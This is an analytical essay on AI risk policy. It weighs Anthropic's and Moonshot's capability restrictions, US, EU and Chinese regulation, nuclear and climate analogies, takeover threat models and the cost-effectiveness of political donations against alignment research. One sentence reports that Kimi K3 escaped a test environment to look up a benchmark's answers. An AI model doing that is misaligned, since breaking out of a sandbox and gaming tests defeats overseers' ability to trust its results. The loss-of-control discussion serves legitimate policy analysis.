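The strict form of this restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Questions about cybersecurity and biology go to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards both strong and precise enough for general release. Sending whole subjects to a weaker model is a strong but imprecise safeguard, and it inconveniences many harmless users. Anthropic meanwhile kept a less restricted version for defenders. By then the programme included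 about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply.

The restriction changed but stayed in place, which counts in its favour. Nine weeks is also a real delay for a company whose lead, in Greenblatt's estimate, might be two to nine months. But Anthropic recovered some of what it gave up. Free use costs it only the computing power, partners were to pay $25 to $125 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) once their credits ran out, and the programme brought a good deal of publicity and goodwill among large customers.

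There is little sign that outsiders caused the decision. No law required it, and Anthropic attributes it to its own tests, although it was talking to American officials about the model. The case is better evidence that clear findings can increase a budget than that campaigners can.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability in October 2026, when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81 percent. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so it can't recall the model or monitor its users. Removing the skill during training therefore makes more sense than training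 the model to refuse, because people who download a model can often undo a refusal easily, while restoring a missing skill takes data and effort.

The 9.5-point cut was small next to the model's overall progress. Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3 percent of the tasks. Attackers could also use a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scores 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count, so the cut lowered the best freely available score by less than 5 points.

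Dropping the dangerous skill doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's business. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of general coding. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on one independent index a month after Moonshot published the weights. A developer that can drop a dangerous skill without losing customers faces almost no alignment tax. Other developers could do the same with little loss, but we can't tell from this episode what Moonshot would do if a safety measure did hurt its business.

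Moonshot was under pressure from several directions, which makes the cause hard to identify. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware a week before the release. The proposal came too late to have prompted the training decision unless Moonshot knew of it in advance. Moonshot says it made the decision because it doesn't want its open models to advance what AI can do in cyberattacks.

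### The call for a slower pace

Company leaders went much further in their public statements in September 2026, when Anthropic's main American rivals supported Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay and the statements of support all came within nine hours. Amodei published the essay days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. The timing suggests that the resignation may have influenced him, but Amodei attributed his change of mind to the speed of recent progress.

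Those who made the statements gave up very little by doing so. Within four days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over whether to coordinate a slowdown at all, and that month's White House accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Outsiders could see no slowdown by November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many capability tests. *The Epoch Brief* noted that month that the result beat the earlier trend. OpenAI roughly matched the record about a week later. Both companies had probably begun work on these models before the September statements, so it may be too early to judge their effect.

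Such statements may still help. Legislators find it harder to argue that a rule would ruin an industry whose leaders have asked for one, and each company now has slightly more reason to think its rivals would accept a common limit.

### State laws in America

American states have done more than Congress to regulate AI, though in small steps. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, submit to audits and build in a way to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply. Much of the industry lobbied against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than their use.

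A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of safety risks. It leaves out the heavier duties in SB 1047. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law's threshold for a large developer is $500 million in annual revenue, so each fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

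New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut that maximum to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions that Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026.

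Outside pressure clearly played a part here, since advocacy groups sponsored and campaigned for these bills from the start. The resulting laws have lasted so far, but they cost companies little. Companies couldn't prevent the laws, but at each stage they or their allies helped to remove the expensive provisions, and most of what remained was what the leading developers already did voluntarily. A disclosure law can still help later, because a legislature that wants to add penalties can build on its definitions and reports.

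### Congress and the president

The most serious attempt at a federal law is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *US Federal*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, it would require developers of frontier models to report on their risks and undergo independent audits, with civil penalties for breaking the main rules. In return, companies would get something they had long wanted, a ban on many state laws about AI development. The ban would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

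The sponsors of the House GAAIA released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, for comment before formal introduction. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) calls it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed it. The White House was already sceptical of strict requirements. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers didn't expect the draft to get out of committee. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed before its new term starts in January will lapse.

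Safety groups were among the draft's fiercest opponents. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on the draft's ban on state laws and ignored its safety provisions. Leicht thinks these groups deliberately bet that public concern was growing and that defeating this deal would lead to a better one. They had also built a very broad alliance, including unions and child-safety campaigners, and most of its members would never trade state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. Leicht liked the draft but doesn't think it would have passed anyway. The worry is that legislators who want to try something new on AI safety will remember what happened to Trahan.

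The same essay gives a discouraging example of political spending. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, spent heavily against Bores, while Public First, a group that favours it, spent heavily in support. Bores lost the primary to the favourite, Micah Lasher, despite backing that Leicht puts at $19 million. Leicht attributes the loss to concentrated political spending attracting opposing money, which can cancel it at a fraction of the price. One primary is thin evidence, though, especially since the winner was ahead from the start.

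The elections in November went better for advocates of regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new agenda. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. The bet against the June draft now looks better than it did at the time.

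But Transformer also found little sign that the issue of AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the campaigners mostly owe the change in Congress to luck. Voters complained about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could respond to those complaints with many AI laws without doing much to prevent a catastrophe.

Any bill would also need President Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of each house overrode a veto. On 14 September, two days after the companies' call for a slowdown, Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy", ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence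 Force. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The softer statements show that the president's language can shift in a few weeks, but it shifted back almost as fast, and the task force is the only one of these steps that created anything. Leicht describes federal AI policy in general as erratic, with officials imposing strict controls by executive order and then losing interest. Such an administration is quite easy to influence, but the changes may not last, so a funder should discount any gain that the president could reverse alone.

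The most demanding proposal is the furthest from becoming law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason magazine. Sanders repeated the call for a full ban in the Senate in early December. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. It is still evidence of how far the range of respectable opinion has moved, since its sponsors have little to gain from a fringe cause.

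### Europe and China

The European Union passed the kind of law American campaigners are asking for, then postponed part of it. Its AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards they needed were late. Laws can therefore be relaxed under pressure, as voluntary promises can, though changing a law takes longer and happens in public.

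The delay matters less for catastrophic risk because the postponed duties mostly concern harm to individuals. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and these turned the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. From December 2026, the same amendment bans apps that make fake nude images. Legislators were relaxing rules that were expensive for ordinary businesses while adding a popular one that costs little.

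China's recent announcements bear on the belief that Beijing will never hold back, which does much to keep the AI race going. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to the news site ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

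None of this has required China to give anything up yet. The export controls proposed in October were still a draft at last report, and they serve the state's interests, since the stated worry is attacks on infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. A government might also publish warnings to encourage its rivals to slow down. Even so, officials who expected to ignore the danger would have little reason to describe it to their own party in these terms, so an American official who reads the essay should be somewhat less sure that talks would be pointless.

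### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Because the AI record is short, people look to older dangers. Those who think governments can restrain themselves usually cite nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

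Those who doubt that pressure can make companies and governments change course cite climate change. Despite public, repeated and mostly correct warnings, annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since governments signed a convention on the problem in 1992.

Three features go a long way towards explaining the difference.

| Feature | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI takeover |
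|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Minutes to days | Decades | Unknown, perhaps days, perhaps years |
| Clarity of evidence | Two ruined cities and many tests | Strong, but hard to see in any one event | Laboratory results and minor incidents |
| Who bears the cost | The leaders who start it and their own people | Largely other countries and later generations | Everyone, including the developer |

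An AI takeover is closer to nuclear war in that it would also harm the people whose decisions led to it, which is the best reason to expect restraint. Criminal misuse of a company's model is closer to climate change, because most of the harm falls on other people.

The evidence on AI is much weaker than in either of those cases. In a small example from the first half of 2026, Anthropic concluded from ambiguous results about biological weapons that it couldn't make a strong public case for industry-wide action, but it held back a model within weeks when faced with a list of actual software flaws. The evidence on AI takeover currently looks more like the ambiguous biological results. Research that makes the danger of takeover as easy to see as a software flaw could do more to encourage restraint than further warnings.

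A faster onset of harm from AI could either increase or reduce the pressure on companies and governments. The prospect of sudden harm frightens people more, but only if they believe in it beforehand, and a sudden takeover would leave nobody the chance to learn from it. A gradual loss of control would come with plenty of warnings, but each might look like an isolated fault that a company could patch before carrying on, much as governments have treated individual floods and heatwaves.

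The nuclear case is also only partly encouraging. Governments restrained the use and spread of nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union still built so many that the world's stockpile reached roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Many people fear that building or running an AI system could itself cause a disaster, in which case restraint that began after production would come too late. Some of the nuclear restraint was also temporary, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026.

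A third case suggests that these features don't explain everything. Damage to the ozone layer was slow, and most of it would have fallen on people other than the chemical companies that caused it. Yet in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and they have almost entirely done so. It helped that a hole had been discovered over Antarctica two years earlier and that few companies made the chemicals, but affordable substitutes were also available. Similarly, in the case of climate change, cheap solar power has done more than decades of warnings to make it easier for governments to cut emissions. In both cases technical work made restraint cheaper and so made agreement easier, which is an argument against treating alignment research and governance as rivals.

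### How selection distorts the lessons

Eighty-one years without nuclear war may reflect luck as much as restraint. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through that period would still have been about 44 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would have been 19 percent. A large enough war would also have left few people to write about the failure of deterrence, so anyone studying the question would find an unbroken record even if most worlds like ours had ended in such a war.

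People also choose their examples after they know how things turned out. Nuclear weapons and climate change are famous because the danger was large and the struggle over it was long. Technologies that governments stopped early and easily rarely become famous, so a list of well-known cases will make restraint look harder than it is. Counting the many weapons and techniques that countries gave up but had little use for makes restraint look easier than it is, because those cases don't show whether countries would restrain a technology worth trillions of dollars.

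The AI cases have their own bias toward companies that make public commitments. Anthropic appears in them so often partly because it publishes its promises, its reasons for changing them and a log of every revision. A company that never promised to pause can't appear as an example of breaking that promise. If a rival quietly delayed a dangerous model because its employees objected, or rushed one out because its investors wanted it released, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

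## How much of the risk could policy remove?

Persuading a company or government to change course does good only if the change makes a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has measured how much less likely, because there has been no AI catastrophe to study. People have instead compared scenarios, surveyed experts and multiplied guesses together. Their estimates of how much risk could be removed range from nearly all of it to 0.02 percentage points, mostly because some estimate the effect of a worldwide halt and others that of a single seat in Congress.

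### Four kinds of catastrophe

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) divides the danger into four parts. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue their own goals and take power from humanity, probably killing everyone. In misuse, people cause a catastrophe with AI, on purpose or through carelessness, for example by making a biological weapon. The other two are authoritarian lock-in, in which something like a worldwide dictatorship becomes permanent, and a war between great powers over AI.

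Policy alone can only postpone a loss of control. A ban on the most capable systems works for as long as governments enforce it, but it doesn't solve the problem of aligning them. Technical work could end the danger permanently, provided every developer able to build such a system uses the solution.

Governments can do more about misuse without new science. They can make developers check who their customers are and protect their models from theft, though neither rule helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. Researchers can remove dangerous skills from a model, as Moonshot did, but another developer may leave them in. Researchers can also work on defences against the weapons themselves, though Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about that because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

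Preventing a war is almost entirely a job for policy. Better alignment might make war more likely, since a government that trusts AI to obey has more reason to build its military around AI, and its rivals have more reason to attack first. The main technical contribution is verification, which is useful only if governments have an agreement to verify.

Alignment research can also make lock-in worse, because an AI system that does what its owner wants is a dependable tool for a dictator. Laws could prevent any one person or agency from controlling the most powerful systems. But governments are the most likely to cause lock-in, and Barnett and Scher acknowledge that someone could abuse the power to shut down AI projects around the world.

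Perfect alignment would therefore leave three of the four dangers in place, but those three need not be three-quarters of the risk. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. If loss of control made up 80 percent of the total risk, a technical solution that everyone used would remove four times as much risk as policies that eliminated the other three dangers.

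### The case for a halt

Barnett and Scher then rate four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. "Light touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies make most decisions. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In the third response, great powers hold back each other's projects by threatening to sabotage them. The last is to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments would probably use it to halt the most advanced development until researchers could show it was safe to continue, which might take decades.

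| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

How much risk policy could remove depends on the policy, and more government involvement doesn't always mean less risk. Compared with a light-touch approach, a national project reduces misuse because fewer people can get hold of powerful models, but it makes war and lock-in more likely and does nothing about loss of control.

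The objection to the national project is that so much has to go right. The government would have to keep its lead, stop terrorists from getting the technology, avoid a war, overcome any shortage of hardware or ideas, align the AI in a hurry, turn its lead into lasting control and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. Even if each of these seven had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be only 48 percent.

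A light touch lets companies race, and Barnett and Scher expect it to lead to the public release of very dangerous models. They also doubt it can last, since governments are unlikely to leave such an important military technology to private companies. Sabotage works only while each country can see its rivals' projects and disrupt them in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) adds that countries might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher therefore consider only the halt acceptable.

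These ratings are judgements based mainly on Barnett and Scher's descriptions of the scenarios, which give no probabilities, so "high" could mean 30 percent or 90 percent. The low ratings for a halt assume that it works, and they would be higher if one country secretly broke it. The rating for lock-in also depends on who is in charge. MIRI considers the danger relatively low if many countries build the off switch together, but more severe if one country imposes a halt after winning a race.

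The conclusion depends on several other assumptions, which Barnett and Scher list. They assume that countries could agree on a long halt and enforce it, that alignment is hard, and that it makes little difference whether America or China builds superintelligence first, because it would probably be misaligned and kill everyone either way. Someone who expects alignment to succeed would care much more about which country builds it first, and might prefer the national project.

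Similarly, in Gan's model of racing companies, most of the risk disappears if they all adopt the same slower pace, but that result depends on assumed formulas.

A funder also needs to know how much a donation changes the chance of getting such a limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt would cut the probability of catastrophe from 40 to 5 percent, and that a $100 million campaign would make a halt one percentage point more likely. The campaign would then reduce the risk by 0.35 percentage points, or 35 basis points, at about $3 million per basis point. If it made a halt only a tenth of a percentage point more likely, each basis point would cost about $29 million. Two people who agree about what a halt would achieve could therefore still differ tenfold in their estimates of the campaign's cost-effectiveness.

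The campaign might also backfire, because officials who come to believe that superintelligence is possible may decide to build it first. If the campaign also made a national project one percentage point more likely, and such a project added 20 percentage points to the risk, the net gain would fall from 35 basis points to 15.

Barnett and Scher partly address the problem of political will by asking governments to build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it. People who doubt that AI will escape control could still support it, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorists. This makes the request easier to grant, but the off switch would remove much less of the risk if governments never used it for a long halt.

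### How experts rate particular measures

Most laws under discussion are far more modest than a halt. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

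Eight measures stood out for how strongly experts agreed on them and how often experts included them in their preferred combination. Each range runs from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
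| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar oversight | 59–79% |
| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |
| Limits set by outsiders that trigger a halt if crossed | 51–78% |

At least 91 percent of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. This is good evidence that lawmakers have many sensible options. It doesn't measure how much risk those options would remove, because the experts rated their agreement and not the size of the effect. Nine in ten experts could agree that incident reports help even if the reports prevented only one catastrophe in a hundred.

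Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. California's SB 53 includes two of the experts' favourite measures, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but backs them with only small fines. Real measures will probably achieve less than the ideal versions the experts rated.

About 41 percent of the experts came from universities, 40 percent from non-profit organisations and only 8 percent, or about six people, from companies. Company engineers might know of practical problems that the others missed, though they also have more reason to dislike regulation. The four risks did not include loss of control, the danger that worries Barnett and Scher most, so the survey is more informative about misuse.

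The results allow a rough comparison between governance measures and technical safeguards. The 27 measures included safeguards such as training models to be harmless, making them resist attacks and removing dangerous knowledge. Only one technical safeguard, filtering, was among the top eight. But the experts were judging methods available in 2024, and research funders are paying to develop better ones. Audits and risk assessments also depend on tests that technical researchers build.

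### The price of a seat in Congress

A funder comparing policy with other options needs an estimate of how much risk a given sum removes. Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (October 2025) gives enough figures to calculate one. Bores had just announced his run for Congress, and Neyman argued that donating to him was one of the best ways to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

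Neyman first estimated how much a donation would raise Bores's chance of winning the Democratic primary. An extra 1,000 votes would change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by fewer than 1,000, which Neyman gave a 1.6 percent chance. He estimated that each extra vote would cost $300, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000, or about $190,000 for each percentage point of win probability.

He then halved this price for donations made before the end of 2025, because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements. Finally, he lowered his estimate of the donations' effectiveness by 10 percent to allow for the chance that they would provoke the AI industry's super PAC, a campaign group that can spend without limit but can't coordinate with candidates. That brought the price to about $105,000 per percentage point, or $85,000 for donations made on launch day.

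The other half of the calculation is about what a win would achieve. Neyman thought existential risk would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government's decisions on AI were generally wise than if they were generally unwise. He gave Congress 10 percent of the government's influence and guessed that having Bores there would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office, such as a cabinet post:

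$$0.05\times 0.10\times 0.02\times 2=0.0002$$

That is 1 in 5,000, or 2 basis points. If each percentage point of the chance of winning costs about $100,000, the equivalent of a certain win costs $10 million, or about $5 million per basis point.

Michael Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the first half of the model, replacing most of the single figures with ranges. Dickens found the structure very reasonable but the answer less certain, with an even chance that the true price lay between $36,000 and $380,000 per percentage point. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of a vote. Dickens also thought the 10 percent allowance for opposing money was too low. If a win is worth 2 basis points, Dickens's range works out to $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point.

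Researchers could narrow that range by studying past elections, and Dickens thought another five to ten hours of reading would help. Studying elections would not show whether Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI, or even what "2 percent better" means. Dickens did not work on this half of the calculation, noting that it is much harder to estimate.

But the price depends on this second half as much as on the first. If a win reduced the risk by a tenth as much as Neyman thought, each basis point would cost $50 million. Small disagreements with his figures are enough to raise the price that much. Someone who put the effect of wise government at 2.5 points, Congress's share at 5 percent and the improvement at 1 percent, and who saw no reason to double the result, would get a price of $80 million, and each of those figures looks at least as reasonable as his.

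The 5-point figure is a forecast of how much risk would differ between better and worse policy. Neyman has elsewhere put the chance of an AI takeover at 25 percent, so he apparently expects wise American decisions to remove risk equal to about a fifth of that. Barnett and Scher expect much more from policy, but they are imagining an enforced worldwide halt, while Neyman was considering better and worse decisions by one government.

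### How the race ended

By April 2026 the price had more than tripled. Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* estimates that an extra $3,500 raised the chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, or roughly $350,000 per point. It was too late for donations to attract endorsements, and the campaign race already had so much money that each extra dollar bought fewer votes. The contest had turned out to be close, which partly offset these effects. If a win was still worth 2 basis points, each basis point would now cost about $17 million.

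But Neyman thought a win had become more valuable. Bores was now famous for his views on AI, partly because the super PAC Leading the Future had made him its main target. If he had won, he would probably have had more influence over other Democrats, and legislators would have been less afraid of the super PAC. Neyman also thought the attacks had helped Bores by winning him favourable news coverage. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began.

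Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote after AI groups spent $19 million supporting Bores and $8 million opposing him. Neyman never put Bores's chance of winning above 30 percent, so the defeat doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

Lasher's record is a bigger problem for the estimate. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. The value of electing Bores was the difference between what he would do in Congress and what the likely alternative would do. If Lasher does half as much to reduce the risk as Bores would have, electing Bores instead would have reduced it by only 1 more basis point, not 2. Neyman expected Bores to make AI safety a priority and to understand it unusually well, so the difference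 was probably not zero.

The spending also shows why a marginal price can't be scaled up. At $105,000 per percentage point, $19 million would have raised the probability of winning by 181 points, which is impossible. Some of the shortfall arises because outside groups can't coordinate with a campaign, but much of it comes from diminishing returns.

A large funder also could not have bought much risk reduction at the original price. Each donor could give the campaign at most $7,000, and only American citizens and permanent residents could give. At $5 million per basis point, reducing the risk by one basis point would have taken more than 700 people giving the maximum. Their donations would also have been public, which Neyman warned could prevent some of them from working in the federal government. An opportunity like this may therefore be useful to individual donors but not to a large foundation.

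### Comparing the price with technical research

Neyman thought the campaign was a much better use of money than any technical research he knew of, because billionaires had already funded most of the best technical projects and because Bores, if elected, could direct public money towards such research. Members of Congress can sometimes add items to enormous spending bills, and Neyman expected a win to bring in an extra $50 million a year for research on existential risk from AI.

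If Neyman was right, a two-year term would have produced $100 million of research for the $10 million price of a win. A 5 percent chance each year of securing $1 billion would justify his figure, but that chance seems high for a new member of Congress, even one whose party was about to win a majority. Neyman also expected government grants to be less well chosen than those made by AI safety specialists. Even if the grants were several times less effective, the campaign would still be a good way to pay for research.

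In December 2025 Neyman judged donations to Bores's campaign to be about 25 times better than donations to ordinary AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover, he judged them about 10 times better.

The gap between those two figures partly reflects how much he values what happens after a takeover has been avoided. Let $p$ be the chance of avoiding one and $q$ the chance that the future then goes extremely well. Neyman puts $p$ at 75 percent and $q$ at 20 percent, and thinks most of the value lies in futures where both happen. For small changes, the chance of such a future rises by about

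$$0.2\,\Delta p+0.75\,\Delta q$$

so a one-point increase in $q$ is worth nearly four times as much as a one-point increase in $p$. This favours work that puts competent and unselfish people in charge of advanced AI, which alignment research does little to bring about. But people disagree about what an excellent future would look like, while almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. A funder who doesn't share Neyman's idea of a good future has less reason to accept the larger multiple.

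The smaller multiple implies that ordinary safety charities spend about $50 million per basis point of risk removed. That figure relies on the same guess about what Bores would achieve. If electing him would have cut the risk by 0.2 basis points instead of 2, his tenfold advantage over these charities would disappear. The figure also isn't specific to technical research, since these charities support other work. A proper comparison would require estimating the effect of particular research projects as explicitly as Neyman did for one politician.

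## How does the ranking depend on how hard alignment is and how much time is left?

How much a research project is likely to achieve depends on how hard alignment is. If the problem needs a few more months of engineering, companies may solve it without outside help. If it needs fifty years of science, even a good project's results may come far too late.

One measure of alignment's difficulty is the number of years people would need to build AGI if they waited until they were more than 95 percent confident it was safe, divided by the number of years they will take on the present course. People who dismiss the problem in effect put this ratio at about 1. By one rough reading, the leading AI companies act as though it is between 1.1 and 1.5, while many researchers at MIRI think it could well be 2 or more.

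If AGI is five years away, a ratio of 1.1 means six extra months, which a leading company's head start might cover. A ratio of 1.5 means two and a half extra years, which by Greenblatt's estimates would take an effort by the US government. A ratio of 2 means five extra years, which only strong international cooperation might allow. So the harder alignment is, the more political change safety requires, and the more it matters whether that change is possible.

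| How hard alignment is | Incentives hard to change | Incentives easier to change |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Let companies fix most faults for commercial reasons, and build defences against misuse (close to Rinehart) | Pass laws against misuse and against concentrated power |
| In between | Find safeguards so cheap that a racing company will adopt them (Shlegeris's ten worried employees) | Combine research with rules that make companies use it (Christiano, Karnofsky) |
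| Very hard | Nothing has much chance (Yudkowsky in 2022) | Negotiate a long international halt (MIRI since 2024) |

These placements are approximate. Most people give some weight to several cells, and a company may be easy to influence even when a foreign government isn't. Anthropic's strategy suits the middle row. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company great if the problems are difficult but within the range of its methods, and thinks things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that range.

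### If alignment is very hard

MIRI used to put technical research first. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. Around 2003 they gave up that assumption and turned to alignment. By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had concluded that their latest research programme had largely failed and were looking for another plan.

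In 2024 MIRI announced that public communication and policy change were its top priority. Harlan Stewart explained in MIRI's newsletter that the organization had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. MIRI continued to support some technical research and started a team to work on the technical side of regulation, for example by looking for weaknesses in companies' safety policies.

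The new hope came mostly from public attention. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in TIME, and the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. That December the Senate's majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. This kind of attention doesn't commit legislators to anything, so it is weak evidence that they will act. But MIRI claimed only that policy was more likely to work than any other plan it knew of, not that it would probably work. If someone's estimate of the chance that research succeeds falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, while their estimate for an international agreement rises from 1 to 2 percent, they will now rank the agreement above research even though they are more pessimistic overall.

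The earlier worked example shows how difficulty can change the ranking. In that example, an AI system is safe if the developer's safety budget is at least as large as the alignment tax. Both are measured in points, each equal to one percent of the developer's speed, and the shortfall between them is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose $100 million can either reduce the tax by 2 points or buy a 1 percent chance of a law that would nearly halt development by adding 80 points to the budget.

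| Difficulty | Mean shortfall | Chance of safety now | Gain from research | Gain from campaign for the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −50 points | 99.4% | 0.15 percentage points | 0.006 percentage points |
| In between | 10 points | 30.9% | 3.6 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| Very hard | 60 points | 0.1% | 0.05 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

Research does about five times as well as the campaign at medium difficulty. When alignment is very hard, the campaign does about sixteen times as well as research, because the 2 points research adds are no use against a shortfall of 60. This is roughly MIRI's reasoning. A funder who is sure that alignment isn't easy, but unsure whether it is medium or very hard, should fund the campaign only if they are more than about 79 percent confident that it is very hard.

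That threshold depends heavily on how far incentives can be changed. If the same money bought a 5 percent chance of passing the law, the threshold would fall to about 3 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that two people who disagree about the campaign may mainly disagree about politics, even if both think they disagree about alignment.

### If alignment is easy

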